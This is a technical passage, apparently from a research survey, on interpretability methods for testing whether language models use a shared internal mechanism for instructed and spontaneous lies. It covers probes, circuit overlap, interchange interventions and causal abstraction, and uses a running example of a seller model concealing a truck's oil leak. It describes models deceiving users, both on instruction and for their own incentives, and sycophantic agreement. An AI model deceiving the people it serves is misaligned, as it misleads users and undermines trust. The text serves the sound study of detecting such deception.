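In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions. For Pythia 1.4B, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.022. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore well above chance, at more than four standard deviations from zero, even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular, at an angle of 84 degrees.

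Random directions are also too weak a baseline for judging how similar the instructed and spontaneous deception directions are. A model's activations vary more along some directions than others, so two directions taken from the same model may align for reasons unrelated to deception. A better baseline is the cosine similarity between a deception direction and a direction for something irrelevant, such as whether the seller mentions the truck's color. To estimate the highest similarity to expect, the investigator can split one condition's examples in half and compare the directions computed from each half. If the two directions from the spontaneous data barely align, a low similarity with the instructed direction may only mean that there were too few spontaneous lies to estimate their direction well.

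Even a precise cosine doesn't show what two directions share. Suppose the instructed and spontaneous directions each consist of a common part plus a part of their own, and all three parts are perpendicular to each other and equally long. The cosine is then 0.5, whether the common part represents a decision to conceal the leak or merely the word "no".

A cosine of zero can mislead too. If two perpendicular signals always rise and fall together in the model's actual activations, a probe on either one gives the same scores. A covariance-weighted cosine allows for this by counting the directions in which activations vary most more heavily:

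cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the covariance-weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ying and colleagues that it predicts probe transfer better than the plain cosine.

Natarajan and colleagues computed such correlations for probes aimed at 16 kinds of deception. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, formed a group with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others. The researchers infer that the model has fewer "deceptive intent" directions than there are kinds of deception. That is plausible, but the scores could also be correlated because of something else that varies with deception in those examples. The same doubt applies to Luikham's cosines between instructed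 and spontaneous directions unless interventions back them up.

### Extracting a circuit and scoring overlap

Unlike a direction, which describes the network's state at one place, a circuit describes a route through the network. To find a circuit, researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes when the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. Researchers also need a clean prompt that produces the behavior, a corrupted prompt that doesn't, and a numerical measure of the behavior. For the car sale, the measure could be the probability of a false "no" minus the probability of a true "yes".

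Testing an edge directly means sending its corrupted value through an otherwise clean run, which takes one run per edge. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe a shortcut called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component u to component v, it estimates the effect as

(output of u on the corrupted prompt − output of u on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the behavior with respect to v's input)

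The first factor is how much the message changes, and the second is how sensitive the behavior is to changes arriving at v. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both factors for every edge. Because this linear estimate is often inaccurate, Hanna and colleagues also took gradients at points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They then kept the edges with the largest estimated effects until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the full model's performance.

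Pruning works in the opposite direction. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with the whole graph and sends a corrupted value along one edge at a time. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search, so the result depends on earlier choices. When either of two routes would be enough, removing one makes the other necessary, and a slight difference in the prompts can decide which one is kept.

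Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. This is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Suppose the circuit for the instructed denial has 10 edges, the circuit for the spontaneous denial has 8, and they share 6. There are 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 distinct edges, so the index is 6/12 = 0.5.

The index penalizes differences in size. If a circuit of 8 edges lies entirely inside one of 80, the index is only 0.1, so the investigator should also report what share of the smaller circuit the larger one contains. The overlap expected by chance also depends on size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) approximates it as k / (2E − k) for two random circuits with k edges each in a graph of E edges. For 200-edge circuits in Mahale's graph of GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, that is about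 0.003. For circuits that keep a third of the graph, it would be about 0.2.

### Overlap between unlike tasks

An early result suggested that models reuse many of the same components across tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to name the recipient, Matthew. In the other, it reads a list of colored objects and has to name the color of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

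The shared heads included those that detect a repeated word and those that copy the answer. In the first task, the repetition of "Robert" determined which name the copying heads ignored, whereas in the second, the repeated object determined which color they copied. A list of heads would not show this difference. In the car sale, a 78% overlap could also occur if one seller retrieved the oil leak to avoid mentioning it and another retrieved it because it was ordered to deny it.

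Merullo and colleagues also looked at the heads that steer the model away from wrong names in the first task. These heads were active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors, and replacing their activity slightly improved the model's answers. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the first task raised accuracy on colors from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads missing from the color task's circuit could therefore help with that task, even though they normally didn't.

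In a broader comparison, Hanna and colleagues studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as tracking which box holds an apple. The median overlap between circuits was 0.11. Even the circuits for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, overlapped by only 0.43.

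Much of the overlap came from components that serve every task. All of the MLP blocks appeared in every circuit, and nearly all the edges common to every circuit ran from one MLP block to another. The researchers call these shared parts an "MLP backbone". Removing it cut the circuits to half their size or less, though the median overlap fell only to 0.10. Two deception circuits would presumably share the backbone with circuits for grammar and geography. An investigator should therefore also extract a circuit for an honest task, such as stating the truck's mileage, and check that the two deception circuits overlap more with each other than with the honest one.

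The result also depends on whether one compares the circuits' parts or how well they perform each other's tasks. Circuits for the form of language shared hardly more parts with each other than other pairs did. Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. By this measure, the form tasks clustered together, apart from the rest. The recovered performance was low, however, with a median of 0.11 between two form tasks and 0.01 to 0.05 between a form task and a use task.

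### Seventy-five circuits for one kind of copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences between circuits are evidence of different mechanisms. It kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The corrupted prompts replaced the repeated words with random ones, which removed the cue for copying.

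The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, three per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Successful swaps across bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
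| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 47% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 96% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 98% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 99% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37, while two circuits extracted from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The realistic ceiling was therefore 0.39, not 1, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency did influence which edges the algorithm kept.

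Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether those edges did anything special. They started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other conditions divided by the rise on the edges' own band. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about 1 point.

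The supposedly specialized edges therefore helped with words of every frequency. They were also unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three extractions. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the accuracy gap between the core and full circuits.

A small home advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed edges to zero instead of giving them corrupted values. It may have been an artifact, but zeroing also left the larger models with hardly any accuracy, so there was little room for a difference. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%.

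The last column comes from interchange interventions. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a run on another band, and counted how often the model then gave the other run's answer. This share, the interchange intervention accuracy, was at least 0.94 for every pair of bands in models with 160 million parameters or more. In the 70M model it was 0.47, about the same as the model's ordinary performance. The best layer for the swap was always fairly late, and in three of the five models it was the last or next to last, so the state may already have held the answer by then. The swaps show that the bands represent the answer in an interchangeable form, but they provide less evidence about how the model found it.

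### Edges, sources and a case with two mechanisms

Source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, would have made the contrast between structure and function hard to see. It preserves every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If the head that fetches "oil leak" feeds twenty later components and the circuit includes one of those edges, a source-level test leaves all twenty intact. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the edges the algorithm selected and corrupts all the others.

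Source-level evaluation therefore overstates how well incomplete circuits perform. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it raised accuracy for the core of edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In a comparison of the two sellers, a source-level test could make the instructed circuit appear to produce the spontaneous lie when connections outside the circuit actually produced it.

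The researchers also tested their method on a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determined which rule to follow. One token meant copying a word from the prompt, and another meant ignoring the prompt and answering from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

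In those six models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21. Repeated extractions for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuit size alone would produce an overlap of 0.14. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be much less separate.

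The overlaps of 0.21 for two mechanisms and 0.37 for one do not support a cutoff between them, because the circuits came from different models and had different ceilings. The overlap was about 27% of the ceiling set by repeated extractions in the first case and 95% in the second, but even these percentages are less informative than the transfer results. The study also does not show that low overlap is usually harmless. Changing how common the words are is a mild change that gave little reason to expect a second way of copying, while an order to deceive and a sales goal differ far more.

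### When many circuits fit

Mahale reports a case in which different circuits did not do the same thing. Mahale extracted circuits for the task with Matthew and Robert from GPT-2 small, varying choices that researchers make in practice, such as how to corrupt an edge and how to score the result. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.04. Agreement between circuits on which examples they got right was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

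Mahale takes this as evidence against treating such circuits as interchangeable. But many of the circuits were very poor. A third had only ten edges, and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, so part of the disagreement may come from circuits that were close to guessing. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy was high. To find out whether two circuits with few common edges do the same job, an investigator has to run each one on the other condition.

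Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many explanations can fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly.

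Those circuits also had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as sets of logic gates. The researchers then started from two proposed algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one.

Language models are very different from this network, and the problem may be smaller in networks that perform more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But the number grew steeply with network size, and the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

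One behavior can have many valid circuits, so a researcher who extracts one circuit from each of the two sellers may get circuits that barely overlap even if both sellers use the same mechanism. One circuit can also have many interpretations, so two identical circuits could still carry out different computations. The amount of overlap therefore does not show whether the sellers share a mechanism.

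## Swapping internal states between the two conditions

A more direct test is to move an internal state from one seller into the other and observe what the second seller answers.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of the model, called the source, into another, called the base. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this operation in a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network.

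One of their examples is a task with four shapes. The right answer is True if the first two shapes and the last two are both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. A simple algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. The base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, where only the first pair matches. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches. The right answer for both inputs is False.

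If some neurons hold the result for the first pair, copying their values from the source to the base creates a run in which neither pair matches, so the network should answer True. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so if the network does answer True, the swap can't have just copied the answer. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passes every such test.

To state this generally, they describe both the network N and the algorithm H as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns each variable X in H a group of network variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that translates the group's activations into a value of X. Parts of the network that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover group. H is an abstraction of N if, for every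 intervention i that the map can translate,

τ(N after i) = H after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into values for H's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on H. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and then making the intervention on H that ω specifies.

Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set D of base–source pairs (b, s),

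IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, Π_X ← s) = H(b, X ← s)]

N(b, Π_X ← s) is the network's answer to the base after the swap, and H(b, X ← s) is the answer the algorithm predicts. The bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

A variable such as "conceal the leak" is unlikely to have a group of neurons to itself. A distributed interchange intervention therefore swaps a subspace, a set of directions that can run across all the neurons in a layer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a compact formula for it. In slightly simplified notation, the swap replaces the base's activation vector h_b with

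h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

The vector h_s comes from the same place in the source run, and the k rows of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. R h_s and R h_b are the source and base runs' coordinates in the subspace those rows span. The formula replaces the base run's coordinates with the source run's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the R that makes the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

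### One switch or two

We can write the competing hypotheses about the two sellers as causal models with the same three inputs. I is 1 if the prompt contains an instruction to mislead. G is 1 if the incentive in the scenario is enough to make the network mislead. B is the answer the network believes is true, "yes" or "no". The output Y is the network's report.

- In the one-switch model, M is 1 if I or G is 1, and otherwise 0. The report Y equals B if M is 0 and is the opposite of B if M is 1.
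- In the two-switch model, M1 = I and M2 = G. The report Y equals B if both are 0 and is the opposite of B if either is 1.

Both models give the same report for every prompt, so we can't tell them apart by observing answers. Swapping states within one condition doesn't distinguish them either. For example, if the source is an instructed lie and the base is an honest instructed run, the base should start to lie whether the subspace holds M or M1.

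Some swaps across conditions distinguish the one-switch model from the two-switch model, but the most obvious swap does not. Suppose the researcher learned the subspace from instructed runs, so that it holds M if there is one switch and M1 if there are two. The table gives the predicted answers when the true fact in the base run is "yes".

| Source | Base and its usual answer | One switch | Two switches |
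|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie | Honest spontaneous run, "yes" | "no" | "no" |
| Honest spontaneous run | Instructed lie, "no" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Spontaneous lie | Honest spontaneous run, "yes" | "no" | "yes" |
| Spontaneous lie | Honest instructed run, "yes" | "no" | "yes" |
| Honest instructed run | Spontaneous lie, "no" | "yes" | "no" |

Moving the state from an instructed lie into an honest spontaneous run produces a lie under both models. M1 feeds the report in every run, so turning it on makes any seller lie, even if spontaneous lies never use M1. The bottom three rows are different because the lie comes from the condition the researcher did not use to find the subspace. M1 is 0 in a spontaneous lie, so swapping M1 can neither transfer the lie nor remove it.

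All five results must hold if the one-switch model is right, but only the bottom three can count against the two-switch model. To use instructed lies as sources for spontaneous bases, a researcher has to learn the subspace from spontaneous runs. That subspace holds M if there is one switch and M2 if there are two. Since M2 is 0 in an instructed lie, the swap should do nothing if there are two switches.

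Swapping the whole residual stream removes this contrast because it moves M1 and M2 together. Under either model, putting the state from an instructed lie into a spontaneous base run would make that run lie, and the same would happen in the other direction.

### Early, middle and late layers

The bottom three rows apply only at layers where M exists and has not yet combined with B. In early layers, the network may represent the order and the sales goal but not yet any decision based on them. A subspace learned from instructed runs would then hold something like "there is an order to deny this", which is absent from spontaneous lies. Even a one-switch network would then behave like a two-switch network in these tests, so a failed swap in early layers is no evidence against a shared switch. In late layers, the network has already computed the report, so a swap carries the source's answer into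 the base whether there is one switch or two. A copied answer in these layers is therefore no evidence for a shared switch.

A decision to mislead may form at different layers for different questions. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used swaps to test which sums each layer held. They could swap each of the three numbers separately through layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate, though the sum of the first two numbers came closest. They infer that a layer can represent different quantities for different inputs. Likewise, if a decision to mislead formed at layer 15 for one question and at layer 20 for another, IIA would be middling at both layers even if the two conditions shared that decision.

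In that experiment, the hypothesis that the swapped subspace held the total passed perfectly at every layer, even where the network had not added anything, because the subspace was large enough to carry everything the answer depended on. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) has a similar result for GPT-2 on the task with Matthew and Robert. Swapping the outputs of the heads that write the name gave an IIA of 0.995. For the earlier heads that determine which name to avoid, the IIA was 0.645, compared with 0.01 for randomly chosen connections. The earlier variable is the harder test, because almost any hypothesis would predict a near-perfect score just before the output.

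### Changing "yes" to "no"

Suppose that in the base run, the seller has only a sales goal. The buyer asks whether the truck leaks oil, and the seller truthfully answers "yes". In the source run, the seller has been told to deceive. The buyer asks whether the timing belt is new, and the seller answers "yes" even though it isn't. The researcher has already learned a subspace from spontaneous runs, and now copies that subspace's contents from the source run into the base run.

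If the subspace holds M and both conditions use it, the base run should now lie about its own fact and answer "no". Neither run gave that answer without the swap, as in the shapes example. If the swap only copied the source's answer, the base run would still answer "yes".

A "no" could also mean that the swap transferred the source's belief, B, instead of M. The timing belt isn't new, so the source's B is "no", and a base that received B without M would honestly answer "no". To rule this out, the researcher needs a second source that lies about a fact whose true value is "yes", for example by denying that the brakes are worn.

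| What the swap carries | Source's fact is "no" and it answers "yes" | Source's fact is "yes" and it answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | "no" | "no" |
| B alone | "no" | "yes" |
| The finished answer, or M and B together | "yes" | "no" |
| Nothing | "yes" | "yes" |

Only M produces "no" with both sources. But a swap that pushes every answer toward "no" would give the same result. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with bases whose fact is "no", where transferring M should produce "yes".

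The table also shows why an average IIA can mislead. If half of the pairs use each kind of source, a swap that transfers only the belief matches the predictions for M half of the time, and so does one that copies the answer. A swap that never transfers M could therefore score an IIA of 0.5. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input. Pairs of honest runs about the same fact inflate IIA in much the same way, because a swap that does nothing gives the predicted answer. The scores that matter come from pairs in which M should change the base's answer, and the researcher should report these scores separately for each column.

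### Learning the map in one condition and testing it in the other

If the researcher learned R from both kinds of lie at once, it could combine a direction for M1 with a direction for M2 and pass every test. The protocol therefore keeps the conditions apart:

1. Set aside some scenarios in each condition for testing.
2. Learn R from the remaining instructed runs, at several layers and token positions, and choose the best place using instructed runs only.
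3. Freeze R and measure its IIA on the spontaneous test runs and on pairs that mix the conditions.
4. Measure the IIA of an R learned from spontaneous runs on the same pairs. This is the ceiling.
5. Measure the IIA of a random subspace of the same size. This is the control.
6. Repeat everything with the conditions reversed.

In each direction, the cross-condition accuracy, the ceiling and the control give the transfer score.

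Freezing R matters because relearning the map in the second condition would test something different. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make this point about attention heads in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They found heads in a small model, Pythia 410M, that responded to the counts of two symbols in a long string. Removing eight such heads lowered the model's accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. But when they replaced the heads' outputs on the written questions, they took the new values from other written questions. Their result therefore concerns which heads matter in both settings, which supports the component claim but leaves the variable claim untested. Testing the variable claim requires moving the states themselves, or at least a frozen subspace, between settings.

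They also found that the results depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Heads chosen with the symbols in one order scored 0.958 out of 1 at reproducing the effect in another order, while the reverse test scored 0.129. That comparison was unfair because one set had 12 heads and the other had 1. With eight heads in every set, scores between different orders still ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. For the same reason, the two subspaces in a deception study should have the same number of dimensions.

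Spontaneous pairs are hard to construct because, as in the guessing game with a secret choice, runs with identical text have identical internal states. If the seller answers "yes" in one run and "no" in another, the states just before that word are the same, so swapping them changes nothing. This may be why Luikham found that classifiers trained on spontaneous runs did poorly at the last token of the prompt. The researcher can instead pair closely matched scenarios in which the network's most likely answers differ, perhaps because the seller's commission is higher in one. The researcher can also have the network reason before it answers, then swap states from after the point where the two texts diverge.

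### Controls for carrying the wrong variable

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how convincing a swap can look without the right controls. In Qwen2.5 7B, an attention head in the first layer seemed to signal whether to add or subtract clock times. Removing the selected heads damaged the answers, a classifier could read task information from those heads, and restoring this head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved the head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, as it should if the head carried "add".

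Swapping in the state from a control prompt that required the same computation as the base prompt raised the measured value by 1.338. The state therefore carried general information about the prompt, and none of the rise was due to the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full set of controls in about 8 of 15 combinations of network and task, and no attention head passed in any of them.

Another control uses a source with the same answer but a different computation. Quirke needed this control for a subspace in Qwen that held information about order, such as which item is largest. Strengthening the subspace raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.222, but sources that shared only the answer had about the same effect. In the hardest cases, the network's top answer did not change.

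In the car sale, the same-answer control for the liar who answers "yes" about the timing belt is a seller who truthfully answers "yes" to another question. If this seller's state affects the base as much as the liar's does, the swap transferred the word "yes". The same-computation control moves the state of an honest instructed seller into an honest spontaneous one. M is 0 in both, so any large effect must come from other differences between the prompts.

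Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state at all. A known task vector raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Honest instructed sellers also have an explicit request in their prompt, to tell the truth. That order might override the state from a spontaneous lie, so the state could fail to make them lie even if both conditions share the switch. If the state from an instructed lie, which sets the ceiling, can't overcome the order either, the test has no power and the failure isn't evidence against a shared switch.

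### A swap that carried something coarser

A swap can also succeed because the swapped state carries a more general variable than the hypothesized one. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) studied how six language models recognize emotions. Some texts named the feeling, while others conveyed it only through a situation, such as a table set for two with an urn across from the widow's seat. Keeman moved internal states from runs on texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them.

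Swaps between different emotions succeeded in all 17 pairs, while swaps between matching emotions succeeded in 75 to 87.5% of 8 pairs. If those states held a particular emotion, a state from a text about rage should not have helped a model recognize grief. Keeman concludes that the state indicated only that the text was emotionally significant, and that the model then identified the specific emotion from the base text.

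That reading holds only if success means naming the base's emotion. Keeman at one point describes success as a shift toward the source's emotion, and by that measure a perfect score would mean that the rage did transfer. Another reason for caution is that swaps between two texts without emotion words, which set the ceiling, succeeded only 45 to 62.5% of the time, less often than the swaps from the other set. The sources with emotion words may have given a stronger signal of some kind.

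For deception, a coarser variable might be "something is at stake" or "change the answer before reporting it". *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When Llama 3.1 8B lied on instruction, the direction that separated true statements from false ones gradually rotated across the layers until it pointed almost opposite to its direction in honest runs. The direction separating left from right rotated in the same way when the model described an object's position from another person's viewpoint, which involves no deception.

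As a control, the source state could come from a harmless game in which both players know that "yes" means "no" and "no" means "yes". If that state makes the car seller deny the leak, the swap carried "give the opposite answer". The two kinds of deception could share that variable without sharing anything specific to deception.

### What researchers have swapped so far

No published study appears to have swapped internal states between instructed and spontaneous deception. Several have done part of this experiment, mostly with instructed lies, using activation patching, a term that covers interchange interventions and similar replacements.

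In an early example, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, with prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 in the lying runs with those from honest runs raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then narrowed the intervention to 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, which worked better. On scientific facts, replacing only these heads' outputs raised accuracy under the lying prompt from 4.4% to 83.0%, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy under the honest prompt from 96.2% to 19.5%.

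Swapping states in the same heads also changed accuracy under other instructions to lie, but not equally well in both directions. When the model was told to answer "in a deceptive manner", inserting states from the honest condition raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 88.7%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy in the honest condition only to 71.1%.

Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the heads might carry a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something about the answer tokens. When the source and the base concern the same statement, transferring M and copying the answer would both make the lying model answer honestly, so the flip does not distinguish between them. A separate analysis makes a copied answer somewhat less likely. It found that attention layers before layer 40 contributed little directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so the 46 heads act well before the network writes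 its answer. The network could still have represented the answer earlier in another form.

*Interpretability of LLM Deception* extended this kind of patching to 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found small sets of layers and attention heads responsible for induced lying.

Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating M. They replaced attention head activations in honest runs with their average over lying runs. If true and false statements are balanced, the average cancels out the individual answers and keeps what the lies have in common. Replacing the activations of a handful of heads in the middle layers recovered most of the effect on the answer and also reversed the truth direction. Doing the same with an equal number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

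Their study also includes spontaneous lies, for instance by a salesperson who wants the commission, but it compares the two conditions only with classifiers trained on the paths that activations take through the layers. The classifiers distinguished three kinds of run, so chance is 33%. Those trained on instructed runs were right 90% of the time on instructed runs and 68% on spontaneous ones. Those trained on spontaneous runs were right 82% of the time on spontaneous runs and 76% on instructed ones. The transfer scores are about 0.71 and 0.75. These are fairly high, but they don't show that lies in the two conditions depend on the same state. Since the researchers already had a causal method for the instructed lies, a natural next experiment would be to patch those heads into the salesperson's honest runs.

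*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares instructed lying with sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Sycophancy can count as spontaneous deception if the model internally represents the user's belief as false, although the user supplies the false answer. Pandey patched connections between attention heads separately in each setting and compared the size of each connection's effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects for instructed lying, sycophancy and the evaluation of false statements had pairwise correlations of at least 0.973.

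The agreement is impressive, but it covers only the 216 connections shared by all three circuits. When Pandey ranked all the heads by importance, the top heads for instructed lying and sycophancy overlapped by 25% in Phi-4 and 74% in Qwen3 8B. A head can also be equally important to two behaviors but carry different information in each. When models agreed with a user about contested opinions, overlapping heads wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Moving a head's state from an instructed lie into a sycophantic prompt would show whether the state carries the same information in both cases.

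Merrill and Srivastava studied only spontaneous deception, in five settings that include the car sale and a card game with bluffing. They used one setting to choose fewer than 10% of each model's attention heads, and found that patching those heads made the models less likely to commit to deception in the other settings. This suggests that spontaneous lies in different situations have something in common. Adding an instructed condition to the same settings would allow a comparison between spontaneous and instructed deception.

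### Lies longer than one word

Unlike the "yes" and "no" answers in the example, real lies can run to several paragraphs, and the twelfth word of one has no particular counterpart in another. The IIA formula still applies if the output's translation function, π_Y, sorts whole replies into categories such as "discloses the leak" and "conceals the leak". After each swap, the researcher can sample many replies and compare the share in each category with the prediction, but deciding where to make the swap is harder.

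One way to get a comparable position in every run is to have the model express its choice in a single word. Campbell and colleagues found that a lying model put filler before "True" more often than before "False", so they started each reply for the model with words such as "The statement is definitely". But the model did not write that opening itself, and a model playing a seller who could have left out the leak now has to deny it or admit it.

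Information about whether to answer honestly or deceptively can be spread over many tokens, even when the answer is one word. In the experiment with 46 heads, patching only the last position raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching the last 5 raised it to 35.2% and the last 25 to 83.0%. Later positions can still receive this information from earlier positions that were not patched. When two long replies differ in length, it is unclear which 25 positions to match between them.

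Merrill and Srivastava offer a way to match runs by what happens in them instead of by word count. They stop a model's written reasoning after a given sentence, sample 50 continuations, and record the share that end in deception. A sentence that raises that share by more than 30 percentage points is a commitment juncture. By majority vote, human readers predicted deception in 26.1% of excerpts that stopped just before the juncture and in 78.7% of those that included it. A researcher could swap states at the juncture in each run, even if it comes in the tenth sentence of one run and the fortieth of the other.

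Many runs have no such juncture. One appeared in 58.2% of one model's deceptive runs and only 16.0% of another's, so this method could leave out most of the lies. Instructed runs may have even fewer junctures, because a direct order to lie can leave the model nothing to decide in its reasoning. A conditional order, such as to deceive the buyer only about faults that would cost more than $500 to repair, would make the two conditions more alike. The instructed seller would then have to work out whether to lie about the leak, and its reasoning might contain a juncture to match with the spontaneous seller's.

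## When a successful swap misleads

A swap can sometimes work even when a network has two separate mechanisms and the researcher has followed the protocol. A subspace learned only from instructed runs may therefore make the spontaneous seller deny the leak even if the two sellers don't share a mechanism. The evidence for this comes from simpler tasks than deception, such as matching shapes and completing sentences about gifts.

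### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

The subspace swaps described above use a linear alignment map, but causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers put no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
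- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the state at each layer identifies the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a state that identifies the input contains everything the algorithm needs. The map can compute the value the algorithm would give its variable and store it in one coordinate. After the swap, the map's inverse can return a state from which the network gives the predicted answer. The map itself computes the algorithm's variable, so the swap can succeed whether or not the network does.

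For the two sellers, a flexible map could therefore make two switches look like one. Because the network's state identifies the prompt, the map itself can compute whether there is an order or a strong enough incentive and output the result as the single switch M.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task of matching pairs, the maps reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights. On the task with Matthew and Robert, they reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights. The largest of those models, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached almost perfect IIA at every stage of training. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover the results from networks that could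 not yet do so.

Linear maps gave much better evidence. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as one would want from a method that detects what a network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and some of their linear maps scored higher than the network, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

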